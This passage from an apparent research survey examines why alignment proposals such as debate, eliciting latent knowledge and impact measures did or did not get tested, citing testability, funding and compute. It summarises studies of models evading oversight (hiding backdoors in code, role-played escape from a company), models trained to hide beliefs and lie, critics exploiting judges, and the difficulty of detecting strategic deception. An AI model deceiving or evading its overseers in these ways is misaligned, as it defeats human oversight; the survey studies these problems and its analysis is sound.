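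Wentworth has defended the theory-first approach at greatest length. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he points out that Newton could not define force, mass and acceleration one at a time. A simple law connecting them showed that he had the right definitions. Researchers who now try to measure how far a neural network divides into separate modules use makeshift definitions, which may count the wrong things. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth adds that trial and error in engineering usually works well only when a good theory has already narrowed the options.

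The argument can be made even more strongly for the learning-theoretic agenda. If someone proves that every agent meeting certain conditions behaves well, an experiment on an agent that meets them will only confirm the proof, and a failure by an agent that doesn't meet them is no evidence against it. A good result could even do harm if it persuaded people that a method was safe for systems far more capable than the one tested.

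The best reply is that experiments can test those conditions. The quantilizer theorem could not have shown that a network trained on 380 recordings of pinball would do worse than plain imitation. One reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* made a similar point about singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning that Wentworth considers a probable foundation. The basic form of the theory describes a learner that considers every possible setting of a network, but real training moves in small steps and may never reach some solutions.

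Wentworth himself uses observation to correct theory. Standard theorems suggest that a system nobody can reliably exploit must act as if it had one consistent set of preferences. Financial markets are very hard to exploit, yet the trades they accept can depend on the order of earlier trades, so he concluded that the theorems' assumptions were too strong. He and his critics therefore disagree about which observations, and how many, are worth collecting. The reader who raised love and humour compared Wentworth's method to that of Aristotle's followers, whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to a general theory.

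The case for waiting to run experiments is much stronger for Kosoy's programme than for Wentworth's. Her programme has yet to specify the training method that an experiment would test, whereas the natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about minds that already exist. Critics complained in 2023 that no major experiment had yet supported the hypothesis. Wentworth answered that he had run small checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that it was hardest to know whether an experiment measured the right thing for the questions that were still open. That is a good reason to distrust any single result, but a broad range of experiments is still worth running, particularly since at the end of 2025 he described the next theoretical step as "wide open".

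### Levels of testing

Quantilizers reached level 3, a toy setting, in 2019, when Carey tested them in games. They would be at level 4 if best-of-n counts as a version of quantilization. Their safety claim is still at level 1, because it rests on a proof and nobody has tested whether a trusted distribution for a highly capable system would be safe enough.

Redirecting a model's goal is at level 2. Researchers have tested whether networks share concepts, whether agents search and whether edits can change their goals. They came closest to running the procedure with the Minecraft-like agent, but found no general search to redirect. The learning-theoretic agenda is at level 1 because, unlike the other two, it has not yet produced a complete method to try.

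## How far testability explains the difference

If testability explains which proposals get tested, proposals that are easy to score should have moved up the scale while the others stayed near the bottom. The table compares the cases on this scale, which runs from 1 (stated only) to 6 (used in deployed systems).

| Proposal | Stated | First run on language models | Level now | Is there a ground truth? | Does one number measure success? | Does the test need a model stronger than its overseer? |
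|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 2018 | 2023 | 5 | Yes, on questions with known answers | Yes, judges' accuracy | Yes |
| Iterated amplification | 2018 | 2021, in a reduced version | 3 (reduced version: 5) | In toy tasks | Only in toy tasks | Eventually |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 2021 | 2022 | 4 for probes, 5 for activation oracles | Only for facts people already know | For probes, but not for ARC's worst-case standard | Yes, one that knows more |
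| Impact measures | 2018 | 2026, in a successor method | 3 (successor: 4) | Yes, in toy worlds | Yes, a side-effect score | No |
| Human feedback | 2017, after a 2015 sketch | 2017, with clear success in 2020 | 6 | In games, but not for chat | Yes, how often people prefer the result | No |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 2023 | 2023 | 5 | Yes | Yes, the performance gap recovered | Yes |
| Quantilizers | 2015 | No known test under that name | 3 | Yes, in games | Yes, except for rare disasters | No |
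| Redirecting a model's goal | 2022 | Not run | 2 | Not for concepts like "what the user intends" | No | No, but perhaps one that plans by general search |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | No complete method yet | Not run | 1 | Nothing to score yet | No | Nothing to run yet |

Testability only partly explains these cases. Impact measures look easier to test than weak-to-strong generalisation, yet work on impact measures slowed sharply at level 3. Debate needs a model that outperforms its judge, which should have held it back, but it reached level 5, partly because researchers found ways to simulate an overseer who lacks the expertise a task requires.

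### Sandwiching

Most of these methods use one of today's gaps in knowledge to represent the gap people expect later. OpenAI had people who knew physics argue in front of people who didn't. Later experiments hid a story from the judge, replaced the human supervisor with a small model, or trained "quirky" models to make known mistakes. In every case the experimenters still had the right answers.

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave this approach a general form called sandwiching, which uses a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. One of her examples was medical advice. GPT-3 had absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, along with a great deal that was outdated or wrong. People with no medical training would try to get it to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or looking anything up, and doctors would then grade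 the result.

Bowman and colleagues describe two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust the model until they believe it is reliable. The experts then check whether it is, and in the outer loop the researchers improve the oversight method and start again. The goal is a method whose inner loop produces a reliable model on the first try, because nobody could run the outer loop on a model that surpasses every expert.

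Their 2022 trial was simpler because participants could not retrain the model, an assistant with 52 billion parameters. The exam questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice collection ranging from school to professional level.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Questions on a long story, with five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
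| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the assistant, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants worked out how to handle an unreliable adviser. They asked it for quotations they could find in the story, or asked about each option separately and restarted the conversation in between. They came to trust its facts more than its arithmetic.

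The participants' confidence is more worrying. On the exam questions, it rose from 54% without the assistant to 80% with it, a bigger increase than in accuracy. When the combined vote had the maximum confidence the scoring allowed, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. An overseer has to know when to trust an answer, and these participants often didn't. The trial also made this easier than it would be in practice by showing them the correct answer after each question, although their accuracy barely improved over time.

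One reader of Cotra's post, *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, thought the most likely failure was a model that looks good to its human supervisors without being good. Sandwiching can catch this if experts grade the work. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that checking is difficult almost by definition once experts can no longer do this, because people need scalable oversight for exactly the tasks whose results they struggle to evaluate. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) adds that as models develop, it will become harder to tell whether supervision has worked.

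Better models made debate possible to test, but they are also leaving researchers with fewer suitable questions for scoring it. *Safetywashing* (2024) names two question sets that researchers commonly use for oversight experiments, QuALITY and GPQA. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a search engine. When Elasky and colleagues looked for material for their 2026 debate experiments, they found that most available benchmarks were either too easy for current models or unreliably labelled.

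### A score for honesty

Until 2025, most debate experiments measured how often the judge was right. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that this measure can reward having no oversight at all. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed whatever the model said would therefore also be right more than 90% of the time, even though the model could just as easily convince that judge of a lie.

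They propose measuring how much better an agent does by telling the truth, which they call the **agent score difference**:

log(judge's belief in the true answer when the agent argues for it) − log(judge's belief in the false answer when the agent argues for that)

Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing the case for it, and the false answer 0.6 after hearing the case for that. The two probabilities needn't add up to one because they come from separate conversations. The score is the difference between their natural logarithms, about 0.29, so arguing for the true answer has the advantage. A judge who believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1, which makes the score zero.

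This is more relevant to a safety claim than accuracy is, because it measures the incentive that training would give a model. It also works for any oversight method, so methods can be compared. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried it on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and some of the agents using a calculator that the judge didn't have. Debate scored highest. Consultancy, the usual baseline in earlier experiments, scored lower than giving the judge no arguments. A single one-sided argument, meant to represent ordinary human feedback, was no better than giving no arguments. Honesty had a larger advantage when the debaters were more persuasive, which agrees with Khan and colleagues' finding.

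The experiment was a small demonstration. Its main weakness is that the agents lied only because the researchers told them to, and a model with its own reasons for lying might argue differently.

### What happens as the gap grows

A safety claim also concerns systems that don't exist yet, so a good score today matters less than how the score changes as models improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that trend in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard, and had many language models play both roles.

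They rated the players with Elo scores, the system chess uses. The Guard's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

A player with a 400-point advantage should therefore win about ten games in eleven. Engels and colleagues then compared each model's rating in a game with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise steadily, and level off once the model played perfectly. A simple counting game showed this pattern.

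They also studied a plan in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The plan works only if every step succeeds, so the probabilities multiply. With five steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the whole plan works only 59% of the time. The last column below gives their estimates for the best number of steps when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

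| Game | What the Houdini does | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among players who vote to remove suspects | The Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues an assigned side before a judge | The Guard, as judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a malfunction in a program | The Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plays an AI trying to escape from a company | The Guard | 9.4% |

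Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Elasky and colleagues cite it as the highest rate of the four games, but a random player almost never wins the other three. The more useful finding about debate is that judges improved with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat.

The results for code show that a rating can measure the wrong thing. More capable Houdinis won more often because they were more likely to write a malfunction that worked, not because they hid it better. Engels and colleagues also assume that the trends continue in a straight line beyond the models they tested, and those models were acting out roles given in a prompt. The researchers would have preferred to train models to behave adversarially, but outsiders can't retrain many of the models in the study.

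### Labelling a lie

Instructed lies are convenient to study because the experimenter knows which answers are lies. Nobody knows this about a model that deceives people for its own ends, which is the case that matters most for safety.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind examine this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A deception detector is any method that predicts when a model is trying to deceive, such as a probe of its activations. To test one, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough of these examples.

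It is often unclear whether a false statement is part of a strategy. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be manipulating its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. One could test this by watching what the dog does when the owner is obviously sceptical. Researchers can vary a model's situation in a similar way, but if a model was trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, its behaviour is probably closer to a reflex than to a plan.

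Role-play adds to the confusion, because a model that thinks it is writing fiction may not be trying to deceive anyone. In one test of honesty, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its character's ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When asked who was likely to write prompts from this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

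Prompts can also change what a model believes. A common way to identify a lie is to ask a question in a neutral setting and check whether the model answers differently under pressure. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, it continued to say so under ordinary questioning. They think it probably believed the claim, so calling itself Qwen would have been a mistake rather than a lie.

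They consider several ways around the problem:

- **Look for any statement the model believes is false**, whatever its motive. Such statements are easier to produce, but someone still has to establish what the model believes.
- **Read the model's written reasoning.** This works reasonably well on current models, which struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. It would label silent deception as honest, and future models may reason in ways that people can't read.
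- **Train a model to hold a known belief and hide it.** Researchers then have to check that the belief took hold, which is the original difficulty.
- **Study deception that arises by itself.** Real cases have even more possible explanations than staged ones.

A detector built on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but say nobody can currently check it.

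In *Did you lie?* (June 2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving tried to create better examples by training 13 models to hide something in their answers while mentioning it in their written reasoning. One model believed the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating a sentence into French, but when the user asked, it said it had no information about their gender. The belief affected its behaviour on a task it wasn't trained to lie about, which is better evidence than the false denial alone.

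Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors and scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. Guessing scores 0.5. On instructed lies, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained models, their medians fell to 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65. The fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning, scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose hidden beliefs appeared in their reasoning.

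Testing a lie detector for AI models is circular. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must first show what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that researchers can detect by some other means, and it leaves out the lies that no other method can detect, which are the ones that would matter most.

Researchers therefore still use instructed lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026) trains its probes on replies in which a model was told to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right. It then tests the probes on other kinds of lie, including wrong answers that a model gives to harmful questions without being told to lie. These are closer to the lies that matter, but their labels are open to the same doubts. When Smith and colleagues tried an earlier version of the harmful questions,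 which asked for a single-letter answer, one model often answered wrongly and then told the user it had done so on purpose, so it was hardly trying to deceive them.

### Where the explanation fits

Testability accounts well for when researchers first ran debate between language models, because no model could sustain an argument when debate was proposed in 2018. It also explains why researchers tested human feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation immediately, since the models and measures already existed, and why they haven't tested the learning-theoretic agenda, which has nothing to run in an experiment.

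Testability explains the case of market making badly. Hubinger proposed it in 2020 as a variant of debate in which a single debater tries, at each turn, to change the judge's mind as much as possible. Bowman and colleagues listed it in 2022 as a good candidate for sandwiching. By 2023, researchers could have tested it with the same models, questions and judges they were using for debate. Yet *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which ran full cycles of market making on language models, describes the existing work as primarily a toy version from 2020. Researchers have some reason to play down earlier work, but even if the paper left out a few experiments, there would still be far fewer on market making than on debate.

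Researchers have yet to run other tests that would take few resources, including a test of an impact penalty for agents in copied computer systems and a sandwiching test for eliciting latent knowledge. They could also test amplification with today's agents and a person who approves each way of splitting a task. None of these tests needs a better model, and a lack of testability doesn't explain why they haven't been run.

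Quantilizers are a different case. They can be tested, but an easy test on a language model would reveal little about the rare disasters they are meant to make less likely, so it would be wrong to treat the missing experiment as an oversight.

The same distinction applies to the safety claims of the most tested proposals. Debate and weak-to-strong generalisation are easy to test on models that answer honestly or lie on request. These tests only indirectly address whether the methods would hold up against a model that deceives its overseers on purpose. Better models alone won't settle that question, because researchers also lack the labels.

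Testability explains well why some procedures had to wait to be tested, and explains even better why there is so little evidence for the safety claims. It explains poorly which proposals researchers chose once they could test several. Testability also depends partly on those choices. Debate became easier to test because researchers spent years finding suitable questions, fairer baselines and better scores for it, and much of that work could have begun with another proposal.

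## Fashion, people and funding

By 2023, any group able to test debate could also have tested market making, but nearly all chose debate. Such choices depend on which ideas researchers find promising, which ones their colleagues respect and which ones funders will pay for. This may not all be fashion, since people can also agree on an idea because it is good.

### The streetlight argument

In an old joke, a drunk man loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) says that most alignment researchers are doing the same, working where progress is easy rather than on the problems that matter. The essay mostly takes this for granted and tries to explain how it came about.

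The main explanation is a selection effect, which Wentworth illustrates with two hypothetical new researchers on short grants, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on. Funders keep paying him because they can easily see that he is producing something, even though it is very hard to measure whether his work makes anyone safer. Over time the field fills up with people like Bob, without anyone being lazy or dishonest. Wentworth accepts that, on this model, the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on.

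The essay also describes how a researcher may come to avoid a hard problem. Carol, who is studying the same problem as Alice, notices that sensor tampering can make a failure undetectable. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors at all, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she might justify this by saying that an easier version still helps a little, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc are less likely to give up on the hard problem this way, and that the field recruits too few of them because it relies on student clubs.

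The story about Carol is hard to test because Wentworth expects someone who gives up one justification to find another. To an observer, Carol looks the same as a researcher who has sensibly decided that a problem is not ready.

The selection effect is easier to check, and two observations weaken the case for it. Funders sometimes support people for years without tangible results, as when Wentworth, Kosoy and ARC received grants for long theoretical projects. Researchers have also left undone easy experiments on market making and on impact penalties for language-model agents. So ease isn't enough to attract researchers, who also need colleagues who will recognise their results as progress.

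The real work on these two problems also didn't go quite as it does in the story. Researchers working on debate at OpenAI discovered the problem of obfuscated arguments, which was about as discouraging as anything Alice found, and published it. Most researchers who experimented on eliciting latent knowledge acted more like Carol and tested versions of the problem whose answers they already knew.

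### What readers replied

One reader doubted that Carol's reaction was common, arguing that researchers gain respect for presenting a new difficulty such as sensor tampering. ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge supports this, since it consists largely of difficulties and made the problem famous. Another reader answered that people used to admit openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends. Both may be right, because a researcher can win respect by describing a difficulty once, but that won't fund a third year of work without a solution.

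The first reader also estimated that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked useful for the main problem, and doubted that Wentworth could persuade them otherwise. Wentworth replied that people seldom claim their work will solve alignment. They say it could be part of a larger solution, which he considers a demanding standard when nobody knows what the larger solution looks like. A third reader, who had met 100 to 200 people in the field over about two years, thought the vast majority did comfortable work. The first and third readers may disagree because they know different people.

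A later reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems on which people can make progress. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Sending a hundred people to work on a problem that none of them can begin would be a waste, but one of Wentworth's supporters, who agreed that researchers working on whatever they could see would eventually solve alignment, thought it would take far too long. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much time is left, and studying researchers' habits can't settle that.

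### Ngo's history of the field

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and now does theoretical research, has tried to explain how the field changed. In *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), he says the change began around OpenAI's founding in 2015. Before then, researchers had mostly tried to develop new concepts for thinking about intelligent agents. Christiano then argued that developers might build human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, so it made sense to work on aligning systems like the existing ones. Ngo thinks events have supported that prediction, but he criticizes the research that followed.

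Around 2018, the three leading proposals for scalable oversight were iterated amplification, debate, and recursive reward modelling, which was Jan Leike's plan to train assistants that help people evaluate harder tasks. Ngo says that Christiano, Irving and Leike then put their effort into training language models with human feedback. They described this as a first step, but mostly never took the next one. Ngo knows of only two attempts at more principled work on scalable oversight inside OpenAI, and says neither got very far.

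Ngo blames a habit of judging research by its expected effect on the world. The future is so uncertain that a clever person can make almost any project look helpful, and will tend to do so for projects that bring money, prestige or influence. People in the field also rarely criticised powerful colleagues who reasoned this way.

Alignment researchers also felt pressure to make their ideas understandable to machine-learning researchers. According to Ngo's *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), machine-learning researchers expected a designer to specify an agent's goal with a reward function, so even the idea of giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language made little sense to them. Ngo now thinks that he and others made a significant mistake by pushing so hard to engage with machine learning on its own terms.

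Ngo's account of what people worked on is more convincing than his claim that nothing followed. OpenAI ran debates between people in 2019 and trained a model to summarise books in 2021, and Google DeepMind trained a model with debate in 2026. But those efforts were small compared with the work on human feedback. Ngo's claims about motives are much harder to check, and he has an interest in the answer because he now works on the kind of theory he thinks the field neglected.

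The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team objected that starting with human feedback was simply good science. If debate had worked without that comparison, nobody would have known whether the debate itself had helped or the human labels alone explained the result. Experiments on debate support this, since its advantage often shrank when researchers chose a harder baseline.

The same critic argued that practical uses help separate real insights from illusory ones, and that people who trust their own sense of deep progress are more likely to fall for intellectual fads. Ngo replied that asking whether a method works yields very little information, and that researchers should study whatever puzzles them, as Darwin did with birds and beetles. OpenAI's debates about physics puzzles offer some support for Ngo. Their most lasting result, the discovery of obfuscated arguments, came from watching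 how people misled a judge, not from any accuracy score.

A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague raised a different problem, which is that groups get no credit for papers they choose not to write. In early 2023 the group discussed several ways to make language-model agents more capable, decided not to publish them, and continued with theory. Over the next two years it had trouble keeping people and raising money. It has been growing since its funding improved in 2026. This is one group's account of itself, but it describes the selection effect from the perspective of a group that lost by it.

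### Counting the people

The most useful figures come from a series of annual reviews. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) draws only on public information and about an hour's work per entry. It gives staff estimates in full-time equivalents.

| Line of work | Estimated staff, 2024 | Publicly announced funding, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on feedback and similar methods | 1,000 or more | Not available |
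| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 10–50 | Not available |
| AI control | 9 | $6.4 million |
| ARC's heuristic arguments | 1–10 | $1.7 million |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | Not available |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | $123,000 |
| Milder optimisation, including quantilizers | Unknown | Not available |

AI control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to undermine its overseers. The review has no entry for impact measures and a couple of sentences on methods that split tasks into parts.

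New research topics can grow quickly. In 2025 researchers reported emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other ways. By the end of that year Arb Research had listed 17 papers and posts on the topic and estimated that 10 to 50 people were working on it. The experiments are fairly easy to repeat, which helps to explain the growth. It isn't a full explanation, because experiments on market making were also fairly easy to repeat.

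The reviews show very large differences in how many people work on each agenda. Even if the estimates are wrong by a factor of five, far more people work on training with feedback than on the learning-theoretic agenda. The estimates are too rough to measure smaller changes. The estimate for training with feedback went from more than 1,000 in 2024 to more than 500 in 2025, but it is unlikely that half of those people left. The estimate for AI control went from 9 to a range of 5 to 50, which is too wide to show whether the number rose or fell.

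Lists of inactive work also need careful reading. The 2024 review includes MIRI's programme on the foundations of agency in its "graveyard" but notes that some of the programme's members continued elsewhere, so a team's ideas may outlast it. The reviews leave out research without a published plan, so an idea that one person is quietly exploring looks the same in them as one that everyone has dropped.

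The figures can't show why people chose their topics. Weak-to-strong generalisation was easy to test, well publicised and useful to companies, so it would have attracted researchers under any of the explanations. A topic that grew or shrank when nothing technical had changed would be more informative, but the reviews are too coarse to identify one.

### What funders asked for

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has been the largest funder of alignment research outside companies. According to Ngo, it gave $30 million to OpenAI, almost $10 million to university groups and $3.75 million to MIRI in 2017. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, said that year that MIRI's theoretical approach had not gained much support among AI researchers, and so might not draw new people into the field.

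This is unusually direct evidence that other people's opinions influenced funding. Ngo objects that Open Philanthropy was relying on the taste of researchers who didn't yet take the danger seriously. But most funders ask specialists to check work they can't assess themselves, and MIRI's theory had few results outsiders could verify.

Funders also publish lists of the research they want. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research offered about $40 million across 21 areas and marked the ones it was most and least eager to fund. The list leaned towards experiments on language models, but it also included estimating how often a model will misbehave in rare cases, which is ARC's subject. Such a list shows what a funder prefers, but finding out whether it affected what researchers work on would require comparing what applicants were doing before and after the call.

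Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how medical researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for particular topics. It took a large amount of money to get a scientist to change topic even slightly. Alignment researchers may be easier to persuade, since many are young and have no laboratory to re-equip.

Short grants can also encourage imitation. One reader of Ngo's history thought that many junior researchers had copied Redwood Research, which developed the work on AI control, without understanding why Redwood had chosen it. Researchers on small grants and training programmes were expected to start building something almost immediately, when they might have done better to spend six weeks reading. The reader suspected that funders and mentors would have welcomed a plan to read first if anyone had proposed one.

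### When the author moves on

The proposals in this report came from very few people. Christiano co-wrote the papers that introduced debate, iterated amplification and eliciting latent knowledge, as well as the 2017 paper on human feedback.

| Proposal | What its authors did later | What happened to the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Irving moved to DeepMind and then to the UK AI Security Institute | Irving continued the theory, and other groups ran most of the experiments |
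| Iterated amplification | Christiano left OpenAI and founded ARC, and Shlegeris turned to AI control | Nobody has clearly run the full cycle beyond toy tasks |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | ARC turned to heuristic arguments | Other groups took up probes and activation oracles |
| Impact measures | Turner became more interested in why agents seek power | Work slowed sharply |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up in 2024 | Many groups continued |
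| Quantilizers | Taylor left MIRI in 2017 | Carey tested them in games, but few others did |
| Natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda | Wentworth and Kosoy are still working on them | Both remain small |

Research on an idea continued after its authors left if other people could repeat an experiment and compare the results. Weak-to-strong generalisation is the clearest case, because anyone with two small models could continue the work. Amplification had no such experiment on language models, and nobody took over when Christiano and Ought moved to other work.

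Impact measures are an exception to this pattern. SafeLife gave other researchers a test they could repeat with few resources, but hardly anyone continued the work. Because the field was small, Turner's change of interests mattered more, and the doubts critics expressed in 2019 probably discouraged newcomers too.

Research on other sciences suggests that losing a leading figure can even help a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, their collaborators published less in those fields, while people who had never worked with them published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers were especially likely to become highly cited.

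This probably doesn't apply to the smallest alignment agendas. A large area of biology has outsiders ready to enter when a dominant figure is gone, but an agenda with three people may have none. Alignment researchers who leave a topic are also still around to explain why they lost faith in it, as Turner did, which may discourage others from working on it.

### How other scientists choose problems

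Biomedical researchers face a predicament much like Alice's. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans used millions of abstracts to map which chemicals scientists had studied together. Papers that made new connections were rare. They were more likely than cautious papers to have a large impact, but the extra reward didn't make up for the risk of ending up with nothing to publish. That risk is lower in alignment, where a thoughtful blog post about a failure can build someone's reputation, though grants that last a few months probably raise it.

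Economists have also tested the streetlight effect directly. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024), Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues ran an online experiment in which people searched among projects of unknown value. Participants who were accurately told that one project was moderately good explored less and could end up worse off than if they had been told nothing.

Debate may have had a similar effect on related proposals such as market making. Once a few groups had shown that debate could be tested, the next group could expect a publishable result from testing it again, while testing market making was still risky. Participants in the experiment could eventually learn what each project was worth, but alignment researchers may find out too late or never, so they have even more reason to rely on each other's opinions.

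### How much fashion explains

Researchers' interest in these proposals has only loosely followed the results. Debate did poorly in experiments in 2020 and 2022, yet people kept working on it until the results improved. Impact measures did well in SafeLife in 2020, but most people stopped working on them. Shared opinion about which idea deserved another attempt explains this difference much better than testability does, since both were testable at the time.

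That opinion rested on arguments that someone could have examined and disputed, though an outsider might call both decisions fashion. Supporters of debate could reasonably blame the early failures on weak debaters or badly designed rules, and some later experiments proved them partly right. Critics of impact measures could reply that SafeLife hadn't settled which changes should count.

Market making looks more like a case of mere fashion. Researchers seem to have passed over it without publishing reasons to think it worse than debate, which had better-known advocates and a growing set of experiments to build on. But many researchers may have considered market making and privately decided against it.

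Fashion therefore explains fairly well which testable ideas people chose, but it explains poorly when they could start. Debate was well known from 2018, but researchers could not test it with language models until the models were able to argue. Fashion also does not explain the largest difference in the figures, which is between training on human feedback and everything else. Most of those thousand or so people work for companies that need the method for their products.

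## Compute, model access and the incentives of AI companies

AI companies own the most capable models and the largest collections of chips. A company may be the only one to run a test because others can't afford the computing, can't retrain the model, or wouldn't gain from the result. These causes need different remedies. A grant can pay for computing, but it can't buy the access needed to retrain a closed model. A company with both the computing and the access may still have no reason to run the test.

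### What the experiments cost

Most of the experiments in these cases were cheap to run. The table uses the experimenters' own cost figures where they reported them. The other estimates assume $3 an hour for a high-end chip, $20 an hour for a participant, $1 for a software patch written by a strong model and 5 cents for a review by a weaker one.

| Experiment | Published figures | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
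| Human feedback on one Atari game, 2017 | $36 of labelling and $25 of computing | $61 |
| One run of an impact penalty in SafeLife, 2020 | Eight hours on one graphics chip | $24 |
| An activation oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters, 2025 | Ten hours on one high-end chip | $30 |
| Overman and Bayati's test with software patches, 2026 | 900 patches and 9,000 reviews | $1,350 |
| Ought's experiments on judging answers, 2019 | 150 hours of participants' time a week | $3,000 a week |
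| Weak-to-strong research by nine copies of Claude, 2026 | $18,000 for five days | $18,000 |
| Debate training at Google DeepMind, 2026 | No price or amount of computing | Unknown |

The $30,000 grant Turner received in 2019 would cover all the costs given here, including one week of Ought's experiments, and leave about $7,500.

A research project costs much more than one successful run because the budget must also cover failed attempts and the researchers' time. In 2026, the founder of a small start-up asked a funder for $1 million to spend a year automating the replication of research. Computing accounted for $250,000 of that, and most of the rest was for staff. For an outside group, the main obstacle to a first test is usually the cost of staff rather than computing.

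### Access to weights and training

Anyone can pay to prompt a commercial model, but reading its activations or retraining it requires its weights, the numbers set during training, which most leading companies keep private. Outsiders can do both with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The work on eliciting latent knowledge relied largely on such models for its probes and activation oracles.

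Researchers outside AI companies have also trained language models to debate. Arnesen and colleagues did so at New York University in 2024, using preference training, which is simpler to run than the reinforcement learning Google DeepMind used in 2026. Also in 2026, Gould and colleagues used best-of-n sampling instead of training. Kenton and colleagues report that adding a critic improved accuracy in that experiment, but optimising the critic added little.

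These substitutes can make results hard to interpret. Kenton and colleagues trained a closed Gemini model on private problems with a private learning algorithm. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model that could already solve most of their problems. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's group limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. The judge stayed reliable in one experiment, but the critic learned to exploit it in the other. The difference could come from the model, the problems, the learning algorithm or the rules of the game, and nobody outside Google DeepMind can rerun the Gemini experiment and change one of these at a time.

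A company can also test whether a method works in the system it uses. When Anthropic tried a weak-to-strong method developed by its AI researchers on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement almost disappeared. An outside group with two small open models would have seen only the improvement.

### The hardware lottery

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term **hardware lottery** for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. One of her examples is the deep neural network. Researchers had the main ideas by the 1980s, but the processors of the time ran them poorly. Many people thought the approach had failed until it took off around 2012, after researchers began using graphics chips originally developed for video games.

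Luck also affected which alignment proposals were tested, although it depended more on the type of AI than on the type of chip. Debate and amplification work through questions and answers in ordinary language. Relative reachability, an impact measure, compares the states of a small world that the experimenter knows completely. When language models became the leading kind of AI, researchers could apply debate to them almost unchanged, but impact measures needed new inputs. This wasn't all luck, since Christiano had argued for working on systems like the ones that already existed.

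Better models can also make a proposal unnecessary. For example, OpenAI's method of splitting books into sections was no longer needed once models could read a whole book at once.

Training software probably also affects which proposals get tested. Companies' software is mostly built to train one model on one reward, which doesn't suit debate because debate has two opposing roles. A company that had built its software around debate might now find ordinary training awkward.

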